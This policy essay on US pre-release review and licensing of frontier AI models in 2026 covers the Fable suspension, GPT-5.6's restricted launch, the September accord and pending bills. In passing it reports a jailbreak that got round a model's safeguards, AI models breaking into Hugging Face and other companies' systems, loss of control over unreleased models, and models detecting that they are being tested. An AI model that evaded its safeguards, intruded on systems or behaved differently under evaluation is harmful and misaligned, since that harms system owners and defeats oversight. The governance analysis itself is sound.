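The framework is voluntary. A developer can ask whether its model is covered, and can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners". It can also help the government choose those partners, which might include a bank or an electricity company that wants to fix its software before criminals get a similar tool. Under the order, the 30 days are counted back from the release to partners, which may come before the public launch, although press reports often describe them as running up to the launch itself.

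Section 3(c) states that nothing in the section authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". This limits only what officials can do under section 3. Section 5 preserves every power that other laws give federal agencies, such as the Commerce Department's power to require licences for exports. Section 5 also states that the order creates no right that anyone could enforce in court.

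The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the review could miss dangerous models if developers decline to take part, if the criteria are too narrow, or if 30 days is too short to find the problems. The order also relies on money that agencies already have.

About a week after the signing, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its findings while they implemented the order. CAISI kept testing models, but the public no longer saw the results. The Journal's report prompted the Office of Senator Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026), addressed to two White House officials.

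### Nineteen days without Fable

At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an order to cut off every foreign national from its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, including those living in the United States and those working for Anthropic. To comply, it disabled both models for all customers, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) reports that Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, told Anthropic's chief executive that this was the goal.

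The government was concerned about a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, had reported it to the administration. Anthropic replied that the technique had found only a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models could find without a jailbreak. A group of cybersecurity experts later made a similar point in an open letter. A US official told Axios that the government had run its own tests, but the government has published neither the order nor its reasons, so outsiders have little basis for judging who was right.

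Anthropic sent engineers to Washington. CAISI and the NSA rejected the company's first changes as inadequate, and the agency heads approved only after further fixes. Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. He stated in his notice that "a license is no longer required" to export the models or transfer them to foreigners in the United States (Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Anthropic had therefore needed a licence in the ordinary legal sense for those 19 days.

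Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* concludes that the order most likely rested on a 2018 export-control law, which lets the Commerce Department inform a company by private letter that it needs a licence for activities that may involve weapons of mass destruction. The department often sends these letters to companies that sell chips to China, but it had never before used one to cut off every foreigner from a product.

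The US lifted the controls in return for Anthropic's agreement to look for and deal with security risks, cooperate with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the option of reimposing the controls if the company broke its commitments or circumstances changed, according to Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*. The British regulator can similarly suspend an offshore operator's safety case, but published regulations specify when it can do so.

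The government had also helped test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before its launch, according to Anthropic. That early access didn't prevent a recall, which is a reason to doubt how much a 30-day review can establish.

### GPT-5.6 and the list of partners

In late June, two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology, asked OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) described this as the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before release.

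OpenAI agreed and opened the model to 20 partners on 26 June. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the government was approving access "customer by customer", according to Quartz (2026). OpenAI publicly described this as a limited preview at the government's request. It also said that such a process should not become "the long-term default", because it kept the best tools from people who needed them, including those defending computer systems (*OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them*).

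CAISI ran more tests, and OpenAI's experts stayed in Washington to answer questions. On 8 July Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light". A White House official rejected that description, saying "No such permission is required or granted." The official said release decisions "rest entirely with the companies" and any testing was voluntary. GPT-5.6 went on general sale the next day.

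Later that month, CNBC reported that Anthropic and OpenAI now also needed government approval for their lists of early-access partners, which they had previously drawn up themselves (cited in Constantin (2026), *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*). A new programme called Gold Eagle would centralise these decisions in one government body (Quartz (2026)). The White House again said participation was voluntary, which CNBC's sources again disputed.

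A bank with early access can find and repair holes in its software before attackers have the same tool, while a competitor without it has to wait. By August, roughly 100 organisations had access, and the government had published no criteria for joining them, according to *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026).

### The unpublished framework

The White House said it had completed the framework by its 1 August deadline (Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026)). On 4 August it went through the document with companies including Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. It had no plans to show the framework to anyone else (Forlini (2026), *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). Even the definition of a trusted partner was unclear, including whether a foreign government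 could be one (Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026)). CBS News reported that the framework was still unpublished on 10 September. It remained unpublished in mid-October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what outsiders still didn't know about it.

In the one decision that did become public, the White House told developers that the programme would not include open-weight models. On the same day Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, said the administration wanted American open-source AI to become the preferred choice of "planet Earth", according to Nextgov's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026). The exclusion fits that ambition but makes little sense as a safety measure, since nobody can recall an open-weight model once it has been released.

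### Is this licensing?

Critics call the arrangement de facto licensing, meaning that a company doesn't legally need permission but has good reason to fear the consequences of going ahead without it.

*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, makes the fullest argument. It argues that no single step created a licence, but that the government now sets the standard and decides who gets a model early and when the public gets it. The recall of Fable is an unspoken threat to any company that refuses. Adam Conner wrote both this article and the October one in Lawfare, a legal publication, so they shouldn't count as independent sources. But *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, had already reached the same conclusion on 26 June. Its author had called the order an involuntary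 preapproval regime when Trump signed it, before the government acted against Anthropic.

The White House is right that the order didn't oblige OpenAI to wait. The disagreement is about what would have happened if OpenAI had refused. Suppose a company has a turnover of $40 billion, or about $110 million a day, and half of its sales depend on its best model. Losing that model for 19 days would cost about $1 billion. Delaying a new model by two weeks would cost about $77 million if it reduced sales by 5 percent over that time. By Braithwaite's inequality, a company that cared only about money would wait if it thought the chance of a shutdown was above roughly 7 percent. Two weeks after the order to Anthropic, OpenAI could easily have put the chance higher.

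Government contracts are another source of pressure, and Tillipman expects them to matter most in the long run. An agency that buys AI can give higher marks to bidders whose models have gone through the review, and later refuse to consider any others. Its contractors will demand the same of their suppliers, so a developer could face the requirement without signing a government contract. Federal guidance on cloud security similarly became the practical condition for selling cloud services to the government, and Congress eventually wrote it into law.

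AI companies also had a recent reason to avoid conflict with the government as a customer. After a contract dispute with Anthropic earlier in the year, the government had labelled the company a supply-chain risk and told agencies to stop using its technology. A court temporarily blocked both measures.

| | Under the order's text | In June and July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the standard? | The NSA director, using a classified benchmark | Officials, case by case |
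| Who checks? | The government, if the developer agrees | CAISI and the NSA |
| When? | Up to 30 days before release to partners | Before and after Fable's launch; during GPT-5.6's limited preview |
| Who can say no? | Nobody | The Commerce Department, through export controls |
| What does refusing cost? | Nothing | Possibly the loss of a model's whole market |

The critics' description fits that summer better than the official one does. It is harder to tell how the system has worked since August, because neither side routinely announces reviews, their length or their outcome.

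### The September accord

In July OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, and several companies later disclosed break-ins by their own models. The administration responded with another voluntary agreement. On 29 September Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX's xAI signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" with Trump. Microsoft, which had attended the August meeting, did not sign.

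The companies promised internal controls on what their models can do and whether they behave as intended, staff with enough authority to oversee those controls, outside audits, and a board committee to review progress. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing", but announced no way to enforce the commitments (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). Writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) welcomed the accord as a path towards self-regulation, but thought other questions about governing these models remained open (*The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*).

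The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the companies met the president's AI task force, which is called the Super Intelligence Force. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists what each company agreed to:

| Promise | Due by |
|---|---|
| Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models | End of December 2026 |
| Engage an outside auditor | End of December 2026 |
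| Announce when its technical safety controls will be ready | End of December 2026 |
| Adopt minimum standards of its own for those controls | End of January 2027 |
| Try to convene independent board members to check that it is keeping its promises | End of January 2027 |

The accord is still nonbinding (Political Wire, *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines*, 2026), and a company that misses a deadline faces no penalty (Faisal, *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, 2026). Nobody has fully defined the "key areas" that the controls must monitor, according to IT之家's *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026), a Chinese report based on Semafor's.

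The promise to hire auditors is the most concrete of the five, but a company meets the deadline just by signing a contract with an auditor, and the auditor has no deadline for finishing any work. Each company will choose its own auditor and, at least until the end of January, may have no internal standards for that auditor to check. TÜV Rheinland missed the breast-implant fraud even though it had fixed standards and years of access to the factory. The accord will produce something useful if the auditors publish critical findings, but the announced timetable doesn't require them to.

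### What a law would supply

De Mooy, an AI governance consultant, accepts that the government should review powerful models before release, but objects that companies and the public can't find out how it decides. She wants it to publish the kinds of capability that trigger a review, so that developers can predict the outcome before they finish training a model. The government did this for decades in its export rules for encryption, publishing the key length at which controls began while keeping its codebreaking methods secret.

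A law could also set a time limit. The order allows "up to 30 days", but it is unclear when that period starts, what justifies extending it, or what happens when it ends. De Mooy suggests letting the company release its model when the period ends, unless the government names a legal power to stop it. This would reverse the rule for a British oil platform, which can't start operating until the regulator accepts its safety case. It would also suit a government that wants to avoid delay.

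Written reasons matter because a company can't fix or contest a fault it hasn't been told about. The EU's AI Office must show a company its preliminary findings before fining it, but the letter that closed Fable gave Anthropic no specific details. De Mooy also wants developers to be able to appeal to another government authority. Tillipman notes that a company might now be able to challenge the visible terms of a government contract, but probably not the classified benchmark behind them.

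Publishing the reasons for decisions would also limit favouritism. The Center for American Progress imagines a president who gives one political party early access to a powerful model before an election and refuses the other, or who holds back a company's model while a competitor in which his family has invested goes ahead. In the actual case, Just Security couldn't see why the government had singled out Anthropic, with which it was already in dispute. There is also some evidence against favouritism, since officials restricted OpenAI two weeks later and let Fable return once Anthropic had made changes. Because the reasons are still secret, neither Anthropic nor an honest official can show whether the government treated the company fairly.

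The arrangement could also disappear quickly. Trump rescinded President Biden's executive order on AI on his first day back in office, and the next president could do the same to this one. The September accord depends on the companies' goodwill. Requirements in government contracts tend to last longer, but they are also the hardest part of the arrangement for the public to see. A statute such as the proposed MONITOR Act, which would require approval before release, would bind later presidents until Congress changed it.

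A statute would help only if Congress wrote safeguards into it, because the export-control law is also a statute and it let the Commerce Department act by private letter. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to let presidents temporarily restrict a model, subject to mandatory disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override. Anthropic, while complying with the order against it, said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a "transparent, fair, clear" process set out in law.

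### The case for speed and secrecy

Supporters of the arrangement think that ordinary regulation is too slow for this threat. Cairncross said in August that a regulatory regime would "strangle" the industry and be "obsolete 48 hours after" officials finished it. He preferred a flexible structure in which companies and the government share information and respond quickly. In September he described governments as "buying time for our systems to become more secure" (CyberScoop's *Governments ‘buying time’ in race between innovation, security, national cyber director says*). A few weeks' head start is very useful if defenders use it to repair software that a new model could break into.

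There are also reasonable arguments for secrecy. Campus Technology points out that publishing detailed tests of hacking ability could show attackers how to evaluate and improve their own systems. Semafor argued that early knowledge of what a model can do in a cyberattack is strategically valuable, and that a government would want to keep it private anyway. It also suspected that the framework contained less than critics feared, because nobody yet knows how to certify a model as safe.

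The argument about speed is strong against detailed technical rules, which take OSHA years to write. But a right to written reasons or an appeal doesn't go out of date when a better model appears. A government can also act first and give its reasons within days.

Even Tillipman, a critic, thinks the test questions should stay confidential. But she would have CAISI publish a common method and accredit outside testers, with the NSA supplying classified details of threats in a separate annex. Disclosing that a review lasted 22 days would not help a hacker, and De Mooy would have the government publish yearly figures on how many models it reviewed, how long it took and what it decided.

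## Bills that would create a licensing agency for AI

A licensing law would give the US government explicit legal power over new AI models, which it now controls informally. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced a licensing bill, the MONITOR Act, on 3 December 2026, according to Targeted News Service. It would require companies to get approval before releasing the most advanced models. Two proposals in the House of Representatives would also let the government block dangerous models, but without a full licensing regime. Congress has passed none of the three.

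### From a Senate hearing to the first bills

In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked a Senate subcommittee for an agency that would license AI work above a certain level of capability and revoke the licences of companies that ignored its safety standards. According to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, OpenAI openly advocated licensing at the time. Federal officials later came to fear overregulation and opposed the states' attempts to regulate the largest models.

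The two senators who led that subcommittee, the Democrat Richard Blumenthal and the Republican Josh Hawley, published a short framework in September 2023. It proposed an independent body to license companies that built sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk uses, such as face recognition. To keep a licence, a company would have had to manage its risks, test models before release and report harmful incidents. One agency would therefore have overseen both general-purpose models and high-risk uses, the two halves of what became the EU Act. The framework gave examples of the models it meant but set no threshold.

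Anderljung and colleagues had discussed licences for both development and release two months earlier, without settling on either. By the time a company needs a release licence, it has already spent the money to develop the model and has it on its servers. Requiring a licence for development lets the regulator stop a project before much money is spent, but there is no model to test yet.

Later bills were narrower. In December 2024, Republican U.S. Senator Mitt Romney and four colleagues introduced a bill to create an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office. It would have overseen the most advanced models, rented computing capacity, and powerful chips, which officials can count much more easily than they can judge a model.

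Hawley and Blumenthal introduced another bill in the U.S. Congress, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. This time they chose the Energy Department, which runs the nuclear weapons laboratories, as the regulator. A company could not have sold an advanced system until it met the bill's safety criteria, according to Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025). The tests would have covered the training data and the model's weights, and evaluators would have attacked the system to look for weaknesses. One of the bill's purposes was to give Congress evidence for later laws.

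The 2025 bill set a fine of at least $1 million for each day of a violation, but losing permission to operate is a much stronger threat. If delaying a new model reduced sales by 5 percent at the company from the last section, which has a turnover of $40 billion, each day of waiting would cost it about $5.5 million. At the minimum fine, a company that cared only about money would release the model and pay.

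### Drug approval as a model

American drug law, the usual precedent for licensing AI, became a true licensing system in stages. In 1937 a liquid medicine made with a poisonous solvent killed more than 100 people. Congress responded in 1938 by requiring companies to submit evidence of safety to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before selling a new drug. But if the FDA did nothing for 60 days, the company could start selling it.

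In 1960 an American company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. At the time, a company could sell a new drug if the FDA didn't object within 60 days. Frances Kelsey, the FDA's reviewer, found the evidence weak and kept returning the application as incomplete, which restarted the 60 days each time, until doctors in Europe discovered that the drug caused severe birth defects. In 1962 Congress required companies to prove that a new drug works and to get FDA approval before selling it.

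In *Certified Safe*, Cole Salvador (2024) adapts this kind of approval to the largest AI projects. His scheme has two main approval stages, one before training and one before deployment, with checks between and after them.

| Stage | A new drug | A very large AI model in Salvador's scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first dangerous step | The company submits its plan for human trials, and the FDA has 30 days to object | The regulator must approve large-scale training |
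| Testing | Three rounds of trials, usually on growing numbers of people | Experiments on the model |
| Before sale | The FDA must approve the drug | The regulator must approve deployment |
| Afterwards | The company reports side effects, and the FDA can withdraw approval | The regulator continues to monitor the model |

A company planning a large training run would first have to find out whether the scheme covered it. Salvador lists this among the five main difficulties with licensing, because a regulator has to filter out safe models before it spends months reviewing them. At the first stage of review, the regulator would have only the company's plan to judge, because nobody would yet know what the model could do. It could ask how much computation the company would use, how the company would protect the weights from theft, and what would make the company stop.

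Once the model existed, experiments would have to show whether it was dangerous. Salvador's second difficulty is making those experiments reliable, which is harder if a model can tell that it is being tested. His third is defining "ready for deployment", which the regulator would need to do at the second gate. The fourth arises if a company skips that gate. An AI developer can publish a model's weights in an afternoon, whereas a drug company needs factories, pharmacies and prescribing doctors to sell a pill on any scale. His last difficulty, keeping the cost of regulation down, applies at every stage.

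The FDA also has an advantage that an AI agency would lack, because it approves a particular drug, at a particular dose, for a stated condition. A trial can therefore compare patients who take the drug with patients who don't. A general-purpose model has no single intended use, and the same model might be acceptable for drafting letters but unacceptable for running a laboratory's equipment without supervision.

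### Three proposals in December 2026

In *The strongest AI bills yet*, published in the AI publication Transformer, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare the three current proposals. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and a system for evaluating advanced models. None would override stronger state laws, which Hashim and colleagues consider a remarkable change in what is politically acceptable.

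| | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act | Revised FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsors | Sen. Schiff | Reps. Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy | Rep. Trahan |
| Main requirement | Approval before release | Compliance with safety standards set by the government | Evaluation, with no binding federal safety standards |
| Who tests | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies | Independent verification organisations |
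| How the government can stop a model | By withholding approval | By ordering a halt | By ordering a halt |
| Republican sponsors | None | One | None |

MONITOR comes closest to the British system for oil platforms. If the regulator did nothing, the company could not release its model, so it would have a strong reason to answer the regulator's questions quickly. Hashim and colleagues describe the bill as in effect formalising what the Trump administration already does. In September, Schiff's *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026) had praised the idea of putting "truly independent monitors" inside AI companies. His bill leaves the testing to private verifiers, while the rival House draft would put government staff inside the companies.

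That draft, the SAFE AI Act, is the most demanding of the three in most respects. Its sponsors published an outline in November and the text on 2 December, according to Targeted News Service. Government evaluators would test a model both before the company used it internally and before release. The Commerce Secretary could block a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous. "No industry gets to police itself," said Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat, in her office's release, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). According to the release, the bill would also include civil penalties and due process for companies.

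The draft goes furthest in trying to control how fast AI improves. CAISI could require a company to "specify" and "adhere to" limits on the growth of its models' capabilities, or on what goes into developing them. It could also require a set level of human oversight, and Hashim and colleagues think this power would allow CAISI to ban fully automated AI research.

Suppose a company used 10^26 operations to train its latest model and was limited to tripling that number each year. It could use 3 × 10^26 operations the next year and 9 × 10^26 the year after. Inspectors could check this fairly well from the company's chips and electricity bills. But the company could still build a much more capable model within the limit if its researchers found a better training method. A limit on capability would avoid this problem, but it would need an agreed way to measure capability, and a company might not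 discover that it had passed the limit until after it had trained the model.

The same draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. If an AI agent broke into a stranger's computers while doing an unrelated task, the stranger would have a claim against the developer, which has far more money than most of its customers. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that this kind of liability is what would give a regulator's other requirements consequences, and that it is also the hardest part to turn into a workable rule.

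Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, wrote the FRONTIER Act with Jay Obernolte, a California Republican. *Congress moves at tech pace* reports that the bill began as part of a 269-page discussion draft on AI as a whole, and that they introduced the part about the largest models seven weeks later, in July. Obernolte is no longer a formal sponsor of the version Trahan revised in November, though she says they are still talking.

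The July text would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to license and oversee the private verifiers, register developers and receive incident reports, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). The Under Secretary would have 180 days to write each of three sets of rules, including minimum requirements for companies' safety frameworks. Any loss of control over a model would count as a critical incident, whereas California counts a loss of control only if it kills or injures someone.

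*The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026) defines a catastrophic risk by the same thresholds of casualties and damage as California does. An official could require a company's framework to address that risk. This is weaker than a limit on how much of the risk may remain, which the revised bill does not set.

Other proposals are stricter or more lenient than these three. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and other lawmakers proposed to ban AI "superintelligence" permanently and create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence to police the industry (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). A more lenient draft, which Anthropic has circulated in Congress, would let the government block a model only in an emergency.

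Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, but any of these bills would still need President Trump's signature, or a two-thirds vote in each house to override a veto.

### Delay

A licensing review could take longer than the gap between AI model releases. The FDA aims to decide on an ordinary new drug within ten months of accepting the application. OpenAI put GPT-5.6 on general sale in July 2026 and released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. A ten-month review of GPT-5.6 starting in July would have had six months left when GPT-6.2 Astra was ready. For the company with $40 billion in turnover, losing 5 percent of sales for ten months would come to about $1.7 billion.

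Licensing also hurts people who would have benefited from a product that it delays or blocks. Sam Peltzman, an economist at the University of Chicago, argued in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973) that the 1962 drug law had more than halved the number of new drugs reaching the market, and had cost patients more than it saved them. New drugs also became scarcer in countries that hadn't passed the law, so the law can't explain the whole decline. But patients who die waiting for a good drug attract less attention than patients killed by a bad one, and an agency blamed only for the second kind of death will tend to be slow. An AI licensing agency would have the same incentive to delay.

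More money and staff can speed up reviews. Since 1992, drug companies have paid fees that let the FDA hire more reviewers, and in return the FDA has had targets for how long decisions take. Reviews have become considerably faster. The Institute for Security and Technology thinks a required review before release would constrain AI developers only "in proportion to CAISI's capacity", because the agency would have to keep up with every major release. It adds that government staff might do the assessments faster than a private assessment industry, which doesn't exist yet, because there are only about five leading developers.

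With only five companies to cover, evaluators could work on site while a model is still in training, as the SAFE AI draft proposes. Much of the review would then be finished by the time the company wanted to launch. This seems the best available answer to the problem of delay. Drug regulators can't do this as easily, because they have to wait to see whether patients in a trial get better or worse.

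Under the SAFE AI draft, the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most other provisions would start after 18 months. If the president signed it on 1 July 2027, they would apply from January 2029. Hashim and colleagues call this the draft's biggest problem. During those 18 months, the government could stop a model in an emergency but would not yet have the standards and evaluators it is supposed to use to identify one.

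### Barriers to entry

A licence costs a large company proportionately less than a small one. If an application costs $20 million in tests, lawyers and staff time, a company with a turnover of $40 billion spends 0.05 percent of its turnover on it, and a company with a turnover of $100 million spends 20 percent. This is one reason to be suspicious when a market leader asks for licensing, as OpenAI did in 2023.

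The usual reply is to cover only the largest developers. The Office of Rep. Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act* says the July bill did this by tying its duties to "substantial" spending on AI research and development, which would leave smaller companies free of "unnecessary federal red tape". Such a threshold spares the $100 million company the burden until it grows large enough to be covered, and by then it can afford lawyers.

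A spending threshold has the weakness that Newsom saw in SB 1047, and the best remedy is again probably to let officials add individual models below the threshold, as the European Commission can. A company whose model is added would have some reason to complain, but there should be few such cases. But no American licence can stop a developer in another country from publishing a model's weights, which Americans could then download.

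Some companies object to outside examination itself. An earlier draft of FRONTIER proposed audits by private verifiers and penalties of $1 million per violation. Patrick Hedger of NetChoice, a technology industry group, warned that they "could risk entrepreneurs' trade secrets", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. The concern is serious because a stolen set of weights could be worth billions. Government evaluators working on the company's premises would put trade secrets at less risk than several private firms with copies of the same files.

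### Capture

The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries commonly obtain regulation and shape it for their own benefit. Economists call it capture when a regulator ends up serving the companies it oversees. This can happen without bribery, because an agency that regulates five companies will hire from them, learn the technology from them and lose staff to them. The Blumenthal-Hawley framework tried to limit capture with strong conflict-of-interest rules, but a rule that barred everyone with a recent interest in an AI company would exclude many of the people who understand the models best.

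Companies can also influence a law before any regulator exists. Politico obtained Anthropic's confidential draft bill in October, and Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarises it. Under the draft, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The danger would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and report an imminent danger within 72 hours of finishing their assessment. Companies could pay their own evaluators, as long as the payment didn't depend on the result.

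Anthropic said that these were sensible policies and that it had advocated them publicly since June. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) argues that the company's business interests had won and that the draft was much weaker than FRONTIER. It also argues that the draft might make a dangerous release legally harder to prevent than it already was. The summer's events give this some support. The Commerce Department used export controls to shut off Fable over a jailbreak, without having to show that 50 people were about to come to harm. Anthropic could fairly answer that such a loosely defined power is open to abuse, but that power had been used against Anthropic, so the company was not a neutral judge of how far to limit it.

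The campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) drew the opposite conclusion in a letter to the Senate that September. ARI and its co-signatories, including Consumer Reports and Common Cause, asked for binding standards set by the government, "not AI companies". This would make capture harder in one respect, because a company would have to influence a public standard that its critics could read. It wouldn't help much if the officials who checked compliance depended on the company for all their information.

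### The Boeing 737 MAX

Aviation has had strict licensing for decades. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify the design of a new American airliner before airlines can carry passengers in it. The FAA certified Boeing's 737 MAX in March 2017. One crashed in Indonesia in October 2018 and another in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people in total.

In both cases a faulty sensor wrongly showed that the aircraft's nose was too high, and software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. The software acted on one sensor at a time. Under FAA rules, no single failure may cause a catastrophe, but Boeing had rated an MCAS malfunction as less than catastrophic, partly because it assumed pilots would react correctly within seconds.

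Boeing did much of the checking that led to the FAA's certificate. American law lets the agency delegate work to a manufacturer's employees, who act on the agency's behalf while the manufacturer pays them. The Transportation Department's inspector general found in 2020 that the FAA had originally delegated 28 of the 87 plans for showing that the MAX met the rules. By November 2016, Boeing's staff were responsible for 79 of 91 plans. The Boeing unit that did this work had about 1,500 employees, and the FAA office overseeing it had about 45.

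A House committee published its own investigation the same year, *The Design, Development and Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX*. It described a simulator test in which a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to MCAS and found the result catastrophic. Some of the employees who represented the FAA knew about the test, but the agency didn't learn of it. In a 2016 internal Boeing survey, 39 percent of the representatives who answered said they had at times perceived undue pressure.

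Boeing had also made MCAS about four times as strong during development, and the FAA engineers who had looked at the earlier version didn't fully understand the change. An AI developer could also change a model after it has been reviewed, without meaning to deceive anyone. If a verifier tests a model in March and the company gives it new tools and further training in April, the approval is based on a version that is no longer in use. A licence therefore needs a rule like the one for British offshore platforms, where a material change has no effect until the regulator accepts it.

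The FAA's power to ground the MAX didn't prevent the second crash either. After the first crash, the FAA estimated that without a fix the MAX might have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. It let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software because it expected that pilots who knew about the danger could handle it. The FAA grounded the MAX three days after the second crash, when most other countries had already done so, and kept it grounded for 20 months.

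A licence still has value. The FAA could ground every American MAX until Boeing corrected the design, and airliners have become very safe under a system that has always relied on manufacturers' expertise. But the certificate's reliability depended on the information that reached the people who signed it. In late 2020 Congress gave the FAA more control over which manufacturers' employees act for it, and banned managers from interfering with them.

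### Who should pay the verifier?

MONITOR and FRONTIER would both use verifiers who don't work for the developer, which is a clear improvement on Boeing's arrangement because they can refuse an unreasonable request without losing their jobs. They can still lose the developer as a client, however, and with about five large developers in the market, that could be a fifth of their business.

Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, an organisation that promotes private verification, said in a statement published by Capitol Releases that he wants a "competitive market of independent verifiers" accountable for real-world outcomes. Competition should make verifiers better at testing and quicker to adopt new methods. It could equally make them more lenient, if developers choose their verifier and prefer one that finds little wrong. Holding verifiers accountable for outcomes does little to correct this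 when the outcome is a catastrophe that may never happen, or may happen years after the verifier has been paid.

An experiment on factory pollution in the Indian state of Gujarat shows how much the method of paying auditors matters. For *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Esther Duflo and colleagues worked with the state's pollution regulator and several hundred factories. Under the existing system, each factory chose and paid its own auditor, and auditors reported a suspicious number of readings just below the legal limit. For a random half of the factories, the regulator assigned the auditor, paid a fixed fee from a central fund and rechecked some of the readings. These auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories they audited then cut their pollution.

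Congress could copy most of this. Developers would pay fees to the Commerce Department, which would choose the verifier, pay it and repeat a sample of its tests. Under FRONTIER's July text, the Under Secretary would license verifiers, so also having the Under Secretary choose one for each developer would be a modest addition. But the experiment measured pollution, and an official can check a pollution reading by taking another. Two competent, honest testers could disagree about whether a model would help someone build a weapon, so repeating their tests would catch less.

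Government evaluators aren't paid by the companies they evaluate, but working in a company's offices for years also creates loyalties. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps at least two resident inspectors at each nuclear plant and has long limited how many years they can stay at one site. AI evaluators would probably need a similar limit, and salaries high enough to make them less eager to work for the companies they evaluate.

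### Deciding without a reliable test

An AI agency would have no equivalent to the failure rate that aviation regulators require. They normally expect a failure that could destroy an airliner to occur less than once in a billion flight hours. Engineers can't fly a prototype for that long, so they calculate the rate from the failure rates of its parts.

Critics conclude that licensing is premature because officials would be guessing, but companies also guess when they release a model, and lawmakers have to decide what happens when the evidence is unclear. Suppose evaluators spend a month on a model and can't tell whether it would help a novice make a dangerous virus. Under Anthropic's draft, the company could release the model because the government would have no imminent danger to point to. A licence that required the company to demonstrate safety, as a drug company must, would keep the model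 off the market.

A licensing agency's choice should depend on which mistakes can be reversed. Kelsey's doubts about thalidomide delayed the sale of a sedative, and if she had been wrong, the American company could have sold it a year later. Mistakenly approving an AI model is also partly reversible if the model stays on the company's own servers, but not once its weights are public, so a law could require much stronger evidence before a company publishes them.

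An emergency power is useful in either case because it covers dangers that appear after approval. On its own, it works only if officials discover the danger in time, which is also the weakness of the EU's interim measures. The SAFE AI draft would give the Commerce Secretary this power and also place evaluators where they are likely to see evidence of danger first.

### Use before release

A model may do some harm before anyone applies to release it. A developer's staff may use a new model for months to write software and run experiments, giving it access to the company's computers. In its letter, ARI complained that AI companies had not been fully open about losing control of unreleased models, and asked for examinations before internal as well as external use. An agency that licensed only releases would examine such a model too late to prevent harm from its internal use.

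Drug law had this gap in 1960. Companies didn't yet need the FDA's permission to test a drug on people, so while Kelsey was refusing to approve thalidomide, the company that wanted to sell it was still able to give it to more than 1,000 American doctors as an experimental drug. The doctors passed it on to about 20,000 patients, including some pregnant women. The 1962 law tightened control over trials too, and led to the rule that a company must submit its trial plan to the FDA before the first human volunteer takes the drug.

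For AI, Salvador's first gate would come earlier, before a large training run. The SAFE AI draft would require a test between training and the first internal use, when evaluators have a model to examine and the company's staff have not yet begun to rely on it. This requirement would be harder to enforce than a licence for release, because internal use isn't public. To detect a violation, the government would need an official on site or a report from an employee.

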